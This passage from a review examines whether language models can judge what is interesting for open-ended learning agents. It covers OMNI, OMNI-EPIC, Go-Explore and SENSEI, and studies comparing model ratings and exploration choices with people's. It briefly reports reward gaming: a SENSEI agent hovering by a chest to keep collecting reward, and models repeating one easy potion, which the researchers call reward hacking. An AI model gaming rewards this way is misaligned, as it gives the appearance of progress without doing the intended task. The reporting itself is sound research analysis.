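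The model did worse with synonyms. In another version of Crafter, the researchers added tasks with different names but the same goal, such as "gather wood" alongside "collect wood". OMNI's agents learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 for learning progress alone and 389 for the oracle's agents. The language model had rejected the synonyms as boring, treating an agent that could collect wood as already able to gather it. But the agent received each task as an arbitrary code rather than in English, so it had to learn "gather wood" from scratch. When Zhang and colleagues explained this in the prompt, the model stopped rejecting the synonyms, and the agents learned 393 tasks.

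The model's original classification was arguably the better description of human interest, since few people who can collect wood would want to learn to gather it, but it was a bad guide to what this agent needed. The oracle counted synonyms as interesting, so it also reflected what helps the agent rather than what appeals to people. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection that a machine may learn most from tasks a person would not choose applies here on a small scale.

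The researchers traced this failure by comparing OMNI with their own list, which nobody will have in a truly open-ended world. They suggest that a language model could detect such mistakes from the agent's results. In early trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 detected that success rates differed between synonyms and changed their judgments.

The experiments also can't isolate the effect of pretraining. GPT-4 had been through post-training. For Crafter, Zhang and colleagues identify the model only as Davinci, a name OpenAI used for both a purely pretrained version of GPT-3 and later versions trained to follow instructions.

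### Letting the model invent the tasks

OMNI-EPIC has no fixed list of tasks. Each round starts with a task picked at random from the archive. The system retrieves five similar tasks that agents have learned and five that they have failed, and shows them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which describes a new task. The system prompts the model for a task that the robot could learn and that is also interesting, which the prompt explains as new, creative, surprising, or useful according to humans.

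A language model then writes the code for a simulated world where the agent can practise the task, including the objects, rewards and conditions for success. If the code does not run, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different.

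If the task passes, an agent trains on it, starting from the skills of the agent that solved the most similar earlier task. If the task is too hard, the system revises it, and if the agent still can't learn it, the system stores it as a failure. The task generator is given these failures so that it can avoid tasks that are currently too hard. In one run, an agent could not push a box onto a moving platform, and the later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

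Faldor and colleagues found that agents learned 63% of the tasks in the median run when they started from earlier skills, and 37% when they started from scratch. The earlier tasks were therefore fruitful in the modest sense that they made later ones easier to learn, but this may be more because the tasks chosen were similar than because they were interesting.

To find out what interestingness adds, Faldor and colleagues removed the request for interesting tasks from the prompt and skipped GPT-4o's check. The resulting tasks were less varied, covering less of a two-dimensional map where each task's position depended on its description and code. Pointless tasks can also differ greatly from one another, so wide coverage doesn't show that tasks are interesting. The researchers report a statistically significant difference, but they ran each version only three times. Even if every run of one version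 had scored higher than every run of the other, an exact, two-sided form of their test would give a p-value of 0.1.

Another measure counts the tasks that agents solve and that a language model rates as interesting compared with earlier ones. OMNI-EPIC also scored higher on this measure, over five runs. But language models both propose and grade the tasks, so a bias they share would raise the score. The grader also approved every task that OMNI-EPIC's agents learned, so OMNI-EPIC's score was just the number of tasks they solved.

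GPT-4o's check may do little in short runs. In the short run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check rejected only one task. It could matter more once the archive is large and repeats are harder to avoid.

Faldor and colleagues did not compare these verdicts with human ones. The 50 people they recruited watched videos of the robot and judged only whether it had completed its task. Their answers agreed with the program that detects success 72.7% of the time. This is some evidence of how reliable the count of learned tasks is, but not of whether the tasks were interesting.

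Other changes to the system show how much it depends on choosing tasks of the right difficulty. When the task generator received random examples from the archive instead of similar ones, the agents learned only 5 tasks. When the failures were left out, the agents learned 7. When the prompt asked for interesting and novel tasks but no longer for learnable ones, they learned none. These results come from single runs, and the last prompt also asked for rich worlds with many objects, which may have made the tasks harder. Still, asking for interesting tasks did not by itself produce tasks the agents could learn.

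### Choosing where to explore

A language model can also choose which situation an agent explores next. Go-Explore, a method that Jeff Clune and others introduced in 2018, saves promising situations in an archive, returns to one of them and explores from there. The original method relied on hand-written rules, such as favouring places the agent had rarely visited. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) instead uses GPT-4 to pick the saved situation and the actions to try, and to decide whether a new situation is interesting enough to save.

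They tested the system on 100 hard puzzles in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. It solved all of them within 150 operations. On average it was 70.8% faster than depth-first search, a standard method that follows each line of calculation to its end before trying another. Science News reports that in a text game about finding a coin in a maze, the system won 22 of 25 games, while the comparison methods won none.

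To see which decisions mattered, Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choices one at a time with random ones, or saved every situation instead of filtering them. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The BabyAI task is to put one object next to another, and the last column gives results for a text-based cooking game.

| Version | Make 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100 | 84 | 92 |
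| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Random choice of saved situation | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Save every situation | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| All three changes | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| Go-Explore with hand-written rules | 38 | 4 | 0 |

Random actions hurt performance by far the most, but picking a sensible action in a kitchen depends more on knowing about cooking than on judging what is interesting. The choices most closely related to interest, where to return and what to save, made little difference in the number puzzles but seemed to help in the longer games. These results are rough because they come from only 25 attempts per game. Without the filter, the BabyAI archive grew to about eight times the size it reached with the filter.

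The games also had fixed goals. The prompt describes a promising situation as one likely to lead to a solution or to more novel situations, so GPT-4 could do well by recognising progress towards the goal. The comparison with hand-written rules puts the older method at a disadvantage, because it normally gets millions or even billions of steps but had only 250 in BabyAI. Lu and colleagues consider GPT-4's success with so few steps one of the main advantages of their approach.

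Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, asked GPT-4 about interest more directly, without a list of boring tasks. They showed it pairs of images from an agent's earlier exploration and asked which was more interesting. They trained a reward function on the answers, so that an agent received more reward in situations GPT-4 would find more interesting. The agent was also rewarded for reaching situations where its predictions were uncertain, and this second reward counted for more once the agent had reached somewhere interesting.

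The SENSEI experiments included two comparison methods that use no language model. Plan2Explore seeks out situations where several models make different predictions. Random Network Distillation has the agent predict how a fixed, random neural network will encode each image, and rewards the agent for its errors. On a simulated desk, the SENSEI agent handled most of the objects more often than either of the others did, while the Plan2Explore agent mostly stretched its arm. In dungeon games with keys, doors and chests, the SENSEI agent completed more of the tasks while exploring freely, and what it had learned then helped it master them faster.

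The desk results come from only three runs, but they are better evidence of a general sense of what people care about than the Crafter repeats. In one version, GPT-4 wrote its own description of the scene, and the agent touched the objects about as often. But Sancaktar and colleagues measured success by contact with objects that designers had put there for the agent to use. GPT-4 could do well by knowing that people use drawers and keys, even if it couldn't tell an interesting use from a dull one.

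The agent did worse when it pursued GPT-4's preferences alone. In one game it learned to carry the key to the chest, then hovered there without opening it. Standing beside the chest with the key earned a high reward, and opening the chest ended the game. The reward for a given view also stayed the same however often the agent had seen it, so the agent could keep collecting it. This was an example of Goodhart's law. Adding a reward for uncertainty was enough to get the agent moving again.

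### Knowing what comes first

A language model could improve an agent's training using only knowledge of which skills help in learning others, without any knowledge of what interests people. Its training text includes many guides to games in which players collect wood before they make a pickaxe. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) used this kind of knowledge directly in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. They point out that methods like OMNI pick tasks for their individual value, without modelling how practice on one task affects the others.

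Before training begins, their language model estimates how much learning each task would help with each of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose it rates the help that collecting wood gives with placing a table at 0.9, and the help that placing a table gives with making a pickaxe at 0.8. The value of wood for making the pickaxe is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, with a further reduction because the path has two links. Adding up such values over all the tasks not yet solved, weighted by their importance, gives the downstream potential of collecting wood, D. The priority of a task is roughly

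priority = recent learning progress × (importance + αD)

where α sets how much the downstream potential counts. The model also forecasts whether direct practice on a task the agent still fails at is likely to pay off yet, which learning progress can't reveal before the first success.

They tried this on 256 goals in Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter, and compared it with learning progress alone. When the aim was to learn one particular task, the method made substantial progress on targets where learning progress alone made little or none. The gains in learning all 256 goals were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse skills it had already learned.

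These gains came from predicting what would help, which didn't require the model to identify what a person would enjoy or admire. Some of OMNI's gains may have the same source. This probably explains little of the main Crafter result, because the sentence filter did as well without any information about which tasks prepare an agent for others. It is a more serious rival explanation in the kitchen, where GPT-4 had to suggest suitable next steps for a beginner.

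Other work uses neither kind of human judgment. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a language model agent that learns to predict its own learning progress, even on goals it has never seen. The agent mastered every goal in a test world called Little-Zoo, while earlier methods failed unless experts supplied extensive knowledge. Herrmann and Schmidhuber had complained that language models have no special information about what they themselves could still learn, but this agent acquires some through training.

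### Whether a filter is enough

OMNI's defenders can reply that a good filter is all the method needs. Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop an agent from rearranging silverware forever. Learning progress already finds tasks of suitable difficulty, so if the language model removes the repeats, it doesn't matter whether the model has taste. Togelius expressed a similar view to Science News, describing language models as a way to fill a gap: "you need a novelty detector, and it works". Tim Rocktäschel, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and University College London, told the magazine that a search space once prohibitively large becomes manageable.

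The reply works well for Crafter. Once the repeats are gone, the remaining learnable tasks are worth learning because the designers built the game around them. A wrong judgment also does limited harm, because OMNI re-sorts the tasks after each round of tests and never reduces a task's probability to zero.

Filtering out repeats works less well for a kitchen, and worse still for a system that writes its own worlds. A kitchen robot could learn to balance a spoon on a tomato, then to turn three mugs to face the window, then to open the fridge whenever the tap is running. None of these tasks repeats another, and the robot would make progress on each, so the filter would let them all through. To reject them, the model has to judge that they are not worth learning. Zhang and colleagues included this judgment in their account of interestingness, but none of their lists of boring tasks tests it.

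A test would require a mix of useful tasks and tasks that are new and learnable but pointless. People with no stake in the method could sort them, and a language model could do the same without worked examples. Researchers could then train agents on tasks chosen by the model, by the people and by a simple similarity filter. If the model were only acting as such a filter, its agents should do no better than the filter's.

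## Studies comparing model ratings with human ratings

Several research groups have compared language models' judgments with those of people who had no stake in OMNI or its successors. They rated mathematics problems, research ideas, photographs and board games rather than robot tasks. These people gave opinions without having to explore anything, so the studies cover only stated interest.

### Eighteen mathematics problems

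*A Matter of Interest* describes the most direct comparison. The researchers recruited 63 people online, asking only those who find mathematics problems interesting to take part. Each person thought about ten problems for at least a minute each, then rated how interesting and how difficult the problems were on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers let people decide for themselves what "interesting" meant.

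There were 18 problems. Eight came from American school competitions, and the researchers wrote a variant of each, for example by changing the numbers or removing a step. One problem was to find the tenth number when counting backward from 100 by sevens, and its variant was to find the fifth. The other two problems, a demanding system of equations and "What is 28 + 13?", were controls that everyone rated.

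Twelve language models then rated each problem 20 times. For each problem, the researchers averaged the people's ratings and each model's ratings. They then calculated R², the square of the correlation between the human averages and each model's averages. An R² of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. The models scored between about 0.48 and 0.78, and Mistral's models agreed with people most closely.

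The split-half baseline was 0.72, so the best model appears to agree with people better than people agree with one another. This is partly because each half contains only half of the raters, which makes its averages noisier than the whole-group averages used to score the models. The usual statistical correction suggests that a perfect model would have scored about 0.92. The baseline is also very uncertain because there were so few problems (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.87).

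One of the 18 problems, the sum 28 + 13, probably made agreement easier. The researchers included it to catch careless raters and excluded anyone who rated its interest above 90. Almost any person or model can tell that it is duller than a competition problem, and a single extreme item can greatly affect a correlation.

Suppose that people's average ratings of the other 17 problems and a model's ratings of them both have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the correlation between them is 0.5, so R² is 0.25. Adding one problem that both the people and the model rate 40 points below the average of the rest raises R² to about 0.54, although the model is no better at judging the other 17.

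These numbers are invented. The control's real effect on R² is unknown because the researchers do not report an R² without it. The control would also have raised the split-half baseline, because both halves of the raters would have put the sum near the bottom. The problems also come in eight pairs of similar variants, which provide less evidence than 16 unrelated problems would.

The main result therefore shows that models can tell dull problems from good ones much as people do, which is roughly the ability OMNI's filter needs. The result is weaker evidence that models can choose well among problems that are all reasonably good.

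### Matching the average but not the spread

The researchers also compared the full distribution of ratings for each problem, because averages don't show how much people disagree. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points by which ratings in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. If five people rate a puzzle 20 and five rate it 80, while a model answers 50 every time, the averages match, but each of the model's ratings would have to move 30 points to match a person's, so the distance is 30.

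| Compared with people's ratings | Average distance in points |
|---|---|
| One half of the people against the other | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 |
| o3 | 21.9 |

Mistral 7B, the smallest of the twelve models, was the only one whose confidence interval overlapped with that of the people.

A large distance can have causes other than overly uniform ratings. A model that spread its ratings just as people do, but rated everything 20 points too high, would have a distance of 20. R² would not reveal this error, because it does not depend on the overall level of the ratings.

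The spread does matter for Mistral 7B, though. The figures above come from models run at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0.3, which makes the answers more predictable, Mistral 7B's distance rose to 19.0, close to that of many other models, so much of its advantage came from randomness. Random variation can look like human disagreement even if the model hasn't learned what people disagree about. Answers that varied most on the problems that divide people would be better evidence of understanding.

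The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. Asking one model the same question 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people. A person with settled tastes would give similar answers each time and could still know that other people disagree.

Pooling different models' answers brought them closer to people's answers. The researchers tried every combination of the twelve models, and the best pool, made up of three Mistral models and o3, had a distance of 9.07, slightly less than the 9.5 between the two halves of the human group. There are more than 4,000 combinations, so the best one could have scored so well by luck. But when the researchers chose the pool using some of the problems and tested it on the rest, the distance was still about 9.1. This check may slightly understate the distance, because a problem could be used to choose the pool and its variant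 to test it. Pooling GPT-5 with o3 barely helped, presumably because their answers were too similar.

A good estimate of the spread of people's ratings could help an explorer, since a task that half of people love may be a better choice than one with the same average rating that everybody finds merely acceptable.

### Interest, difficulty and reasons

Many of the models rated a problem as interesting mainly when they also rated it as difficult. For o3, the R² between its ratings of interest and difficulty was 0.96, so its difficulty ratings predicted its interest ratings almost exactly. Most of the other models were above 0.8. The average for people was 0.47, though part of the gap may be because one person's ratings are noisier than a model's average over 20 answers. Mistral 7B, at 0.41, was again the closest to people.

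In an open-ended system, a model that equates interest with difficulty would add little to what learning progress already provides, and might push the agent towards tasks that are too hard.

Ratings of originality show a similar pattern. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate solutions to design problems, such as how to help people with learning impairments remember information. They gave the same task to two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models' originality scores correlated with those of an earlier expert panel at 0.60 and 0.67, and the people's at 0.44. After the models saw three scored solutions, their correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.76, while the people's rose only to 0.47.

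But the models barely distinguished between different aspects of originality. The raters also judged how clever each solution was, how uncommon, and how far from everyday ideas. People's ratings on these scales correlated moderately with one another and with originality, between 0.45 and 0.67. The models' correlations were much higher, and some reached about 0.99 after the models had seen the examples, which also made them better at predicting the overall score. This is acceptable if a developer needs only the overall score, but it is a serious flaw if the system must distinguish clever tasks from merely unusual ones.

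*A Matter of Interest* also looked at why people find problems interesting. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, 48 contestants rated the importance of 11 possible reasons, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result, and their answers for each reason ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models used only one or two of the four levels for each reason, even over 50 attempts, and only two Mistral models reproduced the contestants' range well. The researchers conclude that models and people generally disagree about why problems are interesting. The evidence more clearly shows that most models' answers vary less than people's, since a model that always calls elegance "quite important" could still match a typical contestant.

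The contestants also rated some past Olympiad problems. The reasons they chose most often were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needed no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. These reasons are different from difficulty, and a problem that needs only elementary methods can still be very hard. Most of the problems had only one or two raters, too few to compare the contestants' ratings with the models'.

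### Problems written by models

The most relevant result in *A Matter of Interest* concerns problems written by language models, because an open-ended system has to judge tasks that a model invented. Mistral 7B, o3 and a Qwen model each wrote 30 competition problems. The researchers discarded 12 as invalid, all by Mistral 7B, and showed 24 of the rest to 30 new participants, who did not know that models had written them. Each problem received 15 ratings. People found the problems reasonably interesting, with average ratings between 59 and 63 out of 100 for each model and no significant difference between models.

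Models were much worse at predicting which of these problems people would prefer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, agreed with people best, but its correlation of 0.336 was not significantly different from zero. That is an R² of about 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the weakest model on the original 18 problems. Picking the highest score from a group of models also tends to exaggerate how good that model is.

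The true correlation could be higher, since with 24 problems the data are compatible with values between roughly −0.1 and 0.65. The average human rating for a single problem was also uncertain, typically by 10 to 15 points in either direction, so even a perfect judge could not have matched the averages exactly.

The researchers suggest that the models did badly because model-written problems differ from human-written ones. When they mapped the problems by the similarity of their wording, the two kinds formed separate clusters. The missing control may matter just as much, because none of the models was trying to write a dull problem, so there was probably nothing as easy to reject as 28 + 13. People's preferences were also hard to guess. Their average rating was 75 for a routine-looking exercise in simultaneous equations by Mistral 7B, but 44 for a question by the Qwen model about numbers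 whose digits add up to 10.

Both explanations are a problem for a system like OMNI-EPIC. Its task generator is already prompted for interesting tasks, so the candidates that reach the judge are machine-made and include few obviously dull ones. The models' ratings agreed least with people's under these conditions.

### Research ideas

*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) reports ratings of machine-made material on a much larger scale. Its system, SciMuse, used GPT-4 to propose joint projects for pairs of research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, based partly on the titles of their recent papers. The study had 110 group leaders rate 4,451 proposals from 1, "not interesting", to 5, "very interesting". The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, but about a quarter of the proposals received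 a 4 or 5.

Gu and Krenn then tested whether a language model could predict the ratings without seeing any of them. They showed it two proposals at a time, along with the titles of papers by the people who had rated them, and asked which proposal would score higher. After more than 20,000 comparisons, they ranked the proposals with Elo, the chess rating system. They measured success by how often a proposal rated 4 or 5 ranked above one rated 3 or lower, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 67.4% of the time with GPT-4o and 60.4% with the older GPT-3.5.

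A small neural network reached 63.2% without reading the proposals. It used a map of about 123,000 scientific concepts that links two concepts if they appear together in a paper's title or abstract. Gu and Krenn trained the network on some of the group leaders' ratings and tested it on others. It was slightly better than GPT-4o at picking the best proposals. About 49% of its top five picks had received a 4 or 5, compared with 46% of GPT-4o's and 24% of all the proposals in the test.

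Some of GPT-4o's success may come from judging relevance. Group leaders tended to give lower ratings when the proposed collaborator's field was far from their own, and GPT-4o was given the titles of their papers. A model that only checked whether a proposal was close to the rater's work would therefore do better than chance. But the test was harder than it looks, because it compared proposals rated by different people. A generous rater's 4 might be a strict rater's 3, and the model had no information about who was generous. Only one person rated each proposal, so there is no split-half baseline for how much better a model could have done.

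The study also provides weak evidence of a gap between interest and predicted impact. Some proposals combined two concepts that another program had predicted would lead to many citations, while others combined two concepts chosen at random. The first group had an average rating of 2.35, compared with 2.45 for the random group. The difference was 1.94 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Proposals with concepts that were already highly cited also tended to have higher predicted impact but lower ratings. Because the citations were predicted rather than real, the result shows little about fruitfulness, but it suggests that a judge trained to predict citations could favour ideas that experts find slightly less interesting.

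The proposals don't seem to have been rated low because a model wrote them. Gu and Krenn had seven PhD students write 148 proposals from similar information, with ten minutes for each and no internet access. Six group leaders in physics-related fields rated these alongside proposals by GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5.2, without knowing who or what had written them. The students' proposals averaged 2.47, GPT-4's 2.50 and GPT-5.2's 2.58, and the differences were not statistically significant. Researchers may find most unsolicited suggestions uninteresting, whoever makes them.

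### Photographs and board games

A model's high rate of agreement with people can mean very little if people give nearly the same answer to everything. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, five people judged whether each of 1,000 Flickr photographs was interesting. When at least four of them agreed, they almost always said yes. GPT-4o matched their answer on 93.6% of the photographs with that level of agreement, but a program that always answered yes would have done better.

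The researchers then showed people and GPT-4o two photographs at a time and asked which was more interesting. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 66.2% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. It agreed on 73.8% of the pairs where at least four of the five people made the same choice, and on 56.5% of the others.

These figures leave out the 36% of pairs for which GPT-4o chose whichever photograph came second, even after the researchers swapped the order. Counting those pairs as coin flips would lower the overall agreement from 66% to about 60%. A developer can detect this bias by asking about each pair in both orders, but would still need another way to decide between the two photographs.

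GPT-4o did slightly better than the other automatic methods the researchers tried. On the pairs where people agreed, a program trained on which photographs Flickr users had marked as favourites matched the human choice 69.6% of the time. Those favourites are a form of revealed interest, because users chose them on their own. Picking the photograph with more comments matched the human choice 68.0% of the time.

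The human ratings may also have been careless. The workers earned one cent per judgment, and many of their explanations were no longer than "nice" or "NEAT". Some of GPT-4o's disagreements with them may come from details the workers missed. In one pair, all five workers chose a bird over an insect, while GPT-4o chose the insect because it was an intricate metal sculpture, which the workers may not have noticed.

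*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge board games they have probably never read about. It uses 121 games related to tic-tac-toe, most of them newly invented. In one, a player needs seven pieces in a row on a 10-by-10 board, and in another, the first player to make three in a row loses. More than 450 people rated how much fun the games would be and estimated who would win, without playing them. About 20 people answered each question about each game.

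When models rated how fun a game was without first reasoning in writing, their ratings matched people's poorly. Models that reasoned first did better, but the improvement was uneven, and more advanced models were not consistently closer to people. Nearly all the written reasoning that Collins and colleagues could inspect covered how challenging a game was and how much strategy it involved. Between 48% and 74% of it, depending on the model, covered novelty, which is half of what OMNI means by interestingness.

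Reasoning may help more with games than with mathematics problems because it is hard to tell whether a new game is fun without imagining how it would play out. On mathematics problems, *A Matter of Interest* found that the reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen were among the worst at matching people's judgments. An open-ended system's tasks are probably more like games, since a robot task can sound exciting and turn out to be trivial or impossible.

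A more capable model can also be worse at estimating human judgments. Collins and colleagues compared estimates of who would win with the results of perfect play, in the games where they could work these out. People's estimates had an R² of 0.62 with perfect play, o3's had 0.71 and GPT-5's had 0.82. GPT-5 analysed the games better than o3, but its estimates were further from people's. This result is about fairness, but the same could happen with ratings of interest. For example, two beginners may enjoy a game that a strong player can see will end in a draw.

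### Pretraining or post-training?

OMNI's claim is about pretraining, but none of these studies compares a pretrained model with its post-trained version. All twelve models in *A Matter of Interest* had been through post-training, so their ratings can't show whether pretraining or post-training made them agree with average human ratings, or which stage made their answers so uniform.

There is good reason to suspect that post-training is the cause. In pretraining, a model has to predict both enthusiastic and hostile reviews of the same film, and it does best by giving each the right probability. Post-training often rewards the answers that raters prefer, which can push a model towards one safe answer instead of the full range. This explanation fits Mistral 7B's results only if its post-training was lighter or different in kind. But Mistral 7B also differs from the other models in size and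 training data, and much of its advantage disappeared at the lower temperature.

Models also repeat themselves when they write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They scored the similarity between answers, up to a maximum of 1, using a program like the sentence filter that Zhang and colleagues tried in Crafter. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

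In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request look similar on this measure even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. In a new sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Neither group collected people's answers to the same requests, and people might also write about rivers quite often.

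Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and compared the average ratings with scores from models. The scores matched people less well when the answers were of similar quality, and when people disagreed about them. Part of this is because leaving out the very good and very bad answers removes the easy cases and so lowers the correlation, just as adding 28 + 13 to a set of problems raises it. But an explorer choosing among several decent ideas still faces the harder cases.

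Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the repetition open. They cite studies that link a loss of variety to post-training, and others that link it to training on machine-written text or to a lack of variety in the original data. Collins and colleagues found that when models estimated who would win a game without reasoning first, their answers were more like one another's than like people's, even across companies. They suggest that the models learned similar assumptions from shared training data, which could mean that the similarity comes from pretraining. But companies may also use similar methods and data for post-training, which would have the same effect.

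Researchers could separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by using open-weight models, since some companies publish both the pretrained and the post-trained version. A pretrained model does not reliably follow instructions, so they would have to present the task as text to continue, such as a half-completed table of survey ratings. If the pretrained version reproduced people's disagreements and the post-trained version did not, post-training would be the cause.

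The cause would matter less to developers if they could restore the variety by changing the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made models' written answers more varied, but a similar attempt with ratings failed. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and in one of two age groups. Its answers changed for stereotyped images, where it preferred a blue car as a man and a pink flower as a woman. With everyday photographs, it gave the same answers for all eight combinations on all 116 pairs in the final comparison. Those pairs may have been unusually clear-cut, because the researchers started with 500 and dropped any where the order of the photographs affected the answer.

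## Experiments that put a model in the place of human explorers

People's free choices are better evidence of what holds their attention than their ratings are. Someone can rate chess 90 out of 100 for interest without ever playing a game, but spending an evening on chess means giving up other ways to spend it. A series of choices also shows how interest changes as people learn something, tire of it and move on, which a single rating can't show. An open-ended system has to make a long series of such choices.

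Even free choices don't always show what interests people. Someone may pick the first option to avoid reading the rest, or an easy one to finish sooner. An experiment on revealed interest should therefore shuffle the options and avoid paying people for particular choices. Researchers have recently had models make the choices in two settings where people had explored freely, a laboratory game about potions and the Picbreeder website.

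### A game with nothing to win

In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Molinaro, Colas and colleagues had 175 undergraduates play alchemists in an online game. Each player could try to make six potions. Four needed two ingredients and two needed four, and each recipe was a fixed sequence that the player had to discover. There were four ingredients and no repeats, so a short recipe had 12 possible sequences and a long one had 24. After each attempt, the flask either filled with the potion or stayed empty. Knowing some recipes could help a player find others. For example, one long recipe was two of the short ones in a row.

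Players first made 12 assigned attempts, two for each potion. They then chose which potion to make in six blocks of 24 attempts. Finally, they took a surprise test in which they had to make every potion four times without seeing whether they had succeeded. The test also included two new potions whose recipes they could work out from the others. Successful potions earned no money or course credit, so a player who only wanted to finish could have made the same easy potion for all 144 free choices.

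Few did. Many worked on one potion until they found its recipe, then moved on to another. Some who had found all the recipes began rotating through them, as if to keep them fresh.

Ordinary learning progress can't explain why someone would stick with an unsolved potion, because the success rate stays at zero until the first success. But a person trying to open a combination lock is getting somewhere, since each failure rules out a combination. Molinaro and colleagues therefore scored each unsolved potion by the share of combinations left to try:

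share left = 1 − (combinations tried ÷ combinations possible)

A player who has tried 9 of a short potion's 12 combinations has a score of 0.25, which drops to 0 once the player finds the recipe. People tended to choose potions that they rarely got right but were close to solving, and this explained their choices much better than ordinary learning progress did. The result fits Schmidhuber's view that interest depends on the learner's own progress, and no single potion was the most interesting to everyone.

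### The same potion again and again

Molinaro and a partly different team later gave the game to language models, in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They turned the game into text and had each of five models play it 50 times, with all its earlier attempts in the prompt. They then compared the results with the choices of the original 175 students. Four of the models were general-purpose. Other researchers had trained the fifth, Centaur, on psychology experiments to imitate people's choices.

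The researchers measured the spread of a player's choices using entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of free attempts that went to each potion. It is 0 for a player who makes only one potion and about 1.79 for a player who tries all six equally often. The table gives averages, and the test scores cover the six familiar potions.

| Player | Correct in free play | Correct in surprise test | Goal entropy | Same potion as last time |
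|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 1.67 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 1.51 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 0.12 | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 0.20 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 0.12 | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 1.41 | 35% |

A high score in free play can mean that a player has stopped exploring. GPT-5 got more than twice as many attempts right as people did, but mostly by making one potion over and over. In about half of its runs, nearly every free attempt succeeded, probably because it had found a recipe during practice and kept using it. A player who knows one recipe out of six will score about 17% on the test, close to what four of the five models scored. The researchers call this repetition reward hacking, meaning that a system exploits an easy source of reward, although nobody had offered the models a reward.

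GPT-5 and Qwen3 also preferred the easy potions, which have two ingredients. The models chose these about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for people. Four of the six potions are easy, so random choice would give 67%, which means people slightly favoured the hard ones.

In every run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often, and it usually kept trying to make that potion without success. A player who never repeated a failed combination would find any recipe within 24 attempts, so Claude must have repeated many failed combinations. This looks more like poor problem solving than a preference for that potion. Centaur switched potions more often than people did but learned little.

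Only a few people played much as GPT-5 did. In the original data, Molinaro and colleagues found a group of eight students who kept to a small set of mostly easy potions. Their accuracy fell from 67% in free play to 46% in the test, but they still remembered more than GPT-5. The later team matched each run of a model with the most similar student across all their measures. Every model was further from its nearest student than students typically were from one another.

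### Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attempts to change the others

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. It repeated potions, chose easy ones (62% of the time) and rotated through the full set about as often as people did. It also learned nearly every recipe. Its choices were a little less evenly spread than people's, and how much it learned varied much less from run to run than it did from person to person. Still, the other models' habit of repeating one potion can't be something that every language model picks up from human text.

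The researchers tried several ways to make the models more like people. In one, they told the models to reason in up to 100 words before each choice. In another, they told the models to act as a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit. In a third, they replaced the potions with acrobatic moves.

| Version | GPT-5, entropy | GPT-5, repeats | Gemini 2.5 Pro, entropy | Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeats |
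|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | 93% | 1.51 | 53% |
| With reasoning | 0.04 | 98% | 1.70 | 30% |
| As a student | 0.08 | 95% | 1.56 | 33% |
| Acrobatic moves | 0.00 | 99% | 1.02 | 60% |

None of these changes got GPT-5 to explore. Gemini became less repetitive than people when it reasoned or played a student, and its choices narrowed when the game was about acrobatics. Its close match to people therefore depends partly on the wording. Reasoning cut Qwen3's repeats from 94% to 69%, but the model still concentrated on far fewer potions than people did. The prompts did not include the model's earlier reasoning, so a model with a plan to learn the potions one by one had to generate that plan again at every step.

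Replacing the key words with invented ones, such as "dax" for "potion", did not change the overall pattern. Claude did much better at the acrobatics, getting 45% of its free attempts right, but it still repeated the same move 96% of the time.

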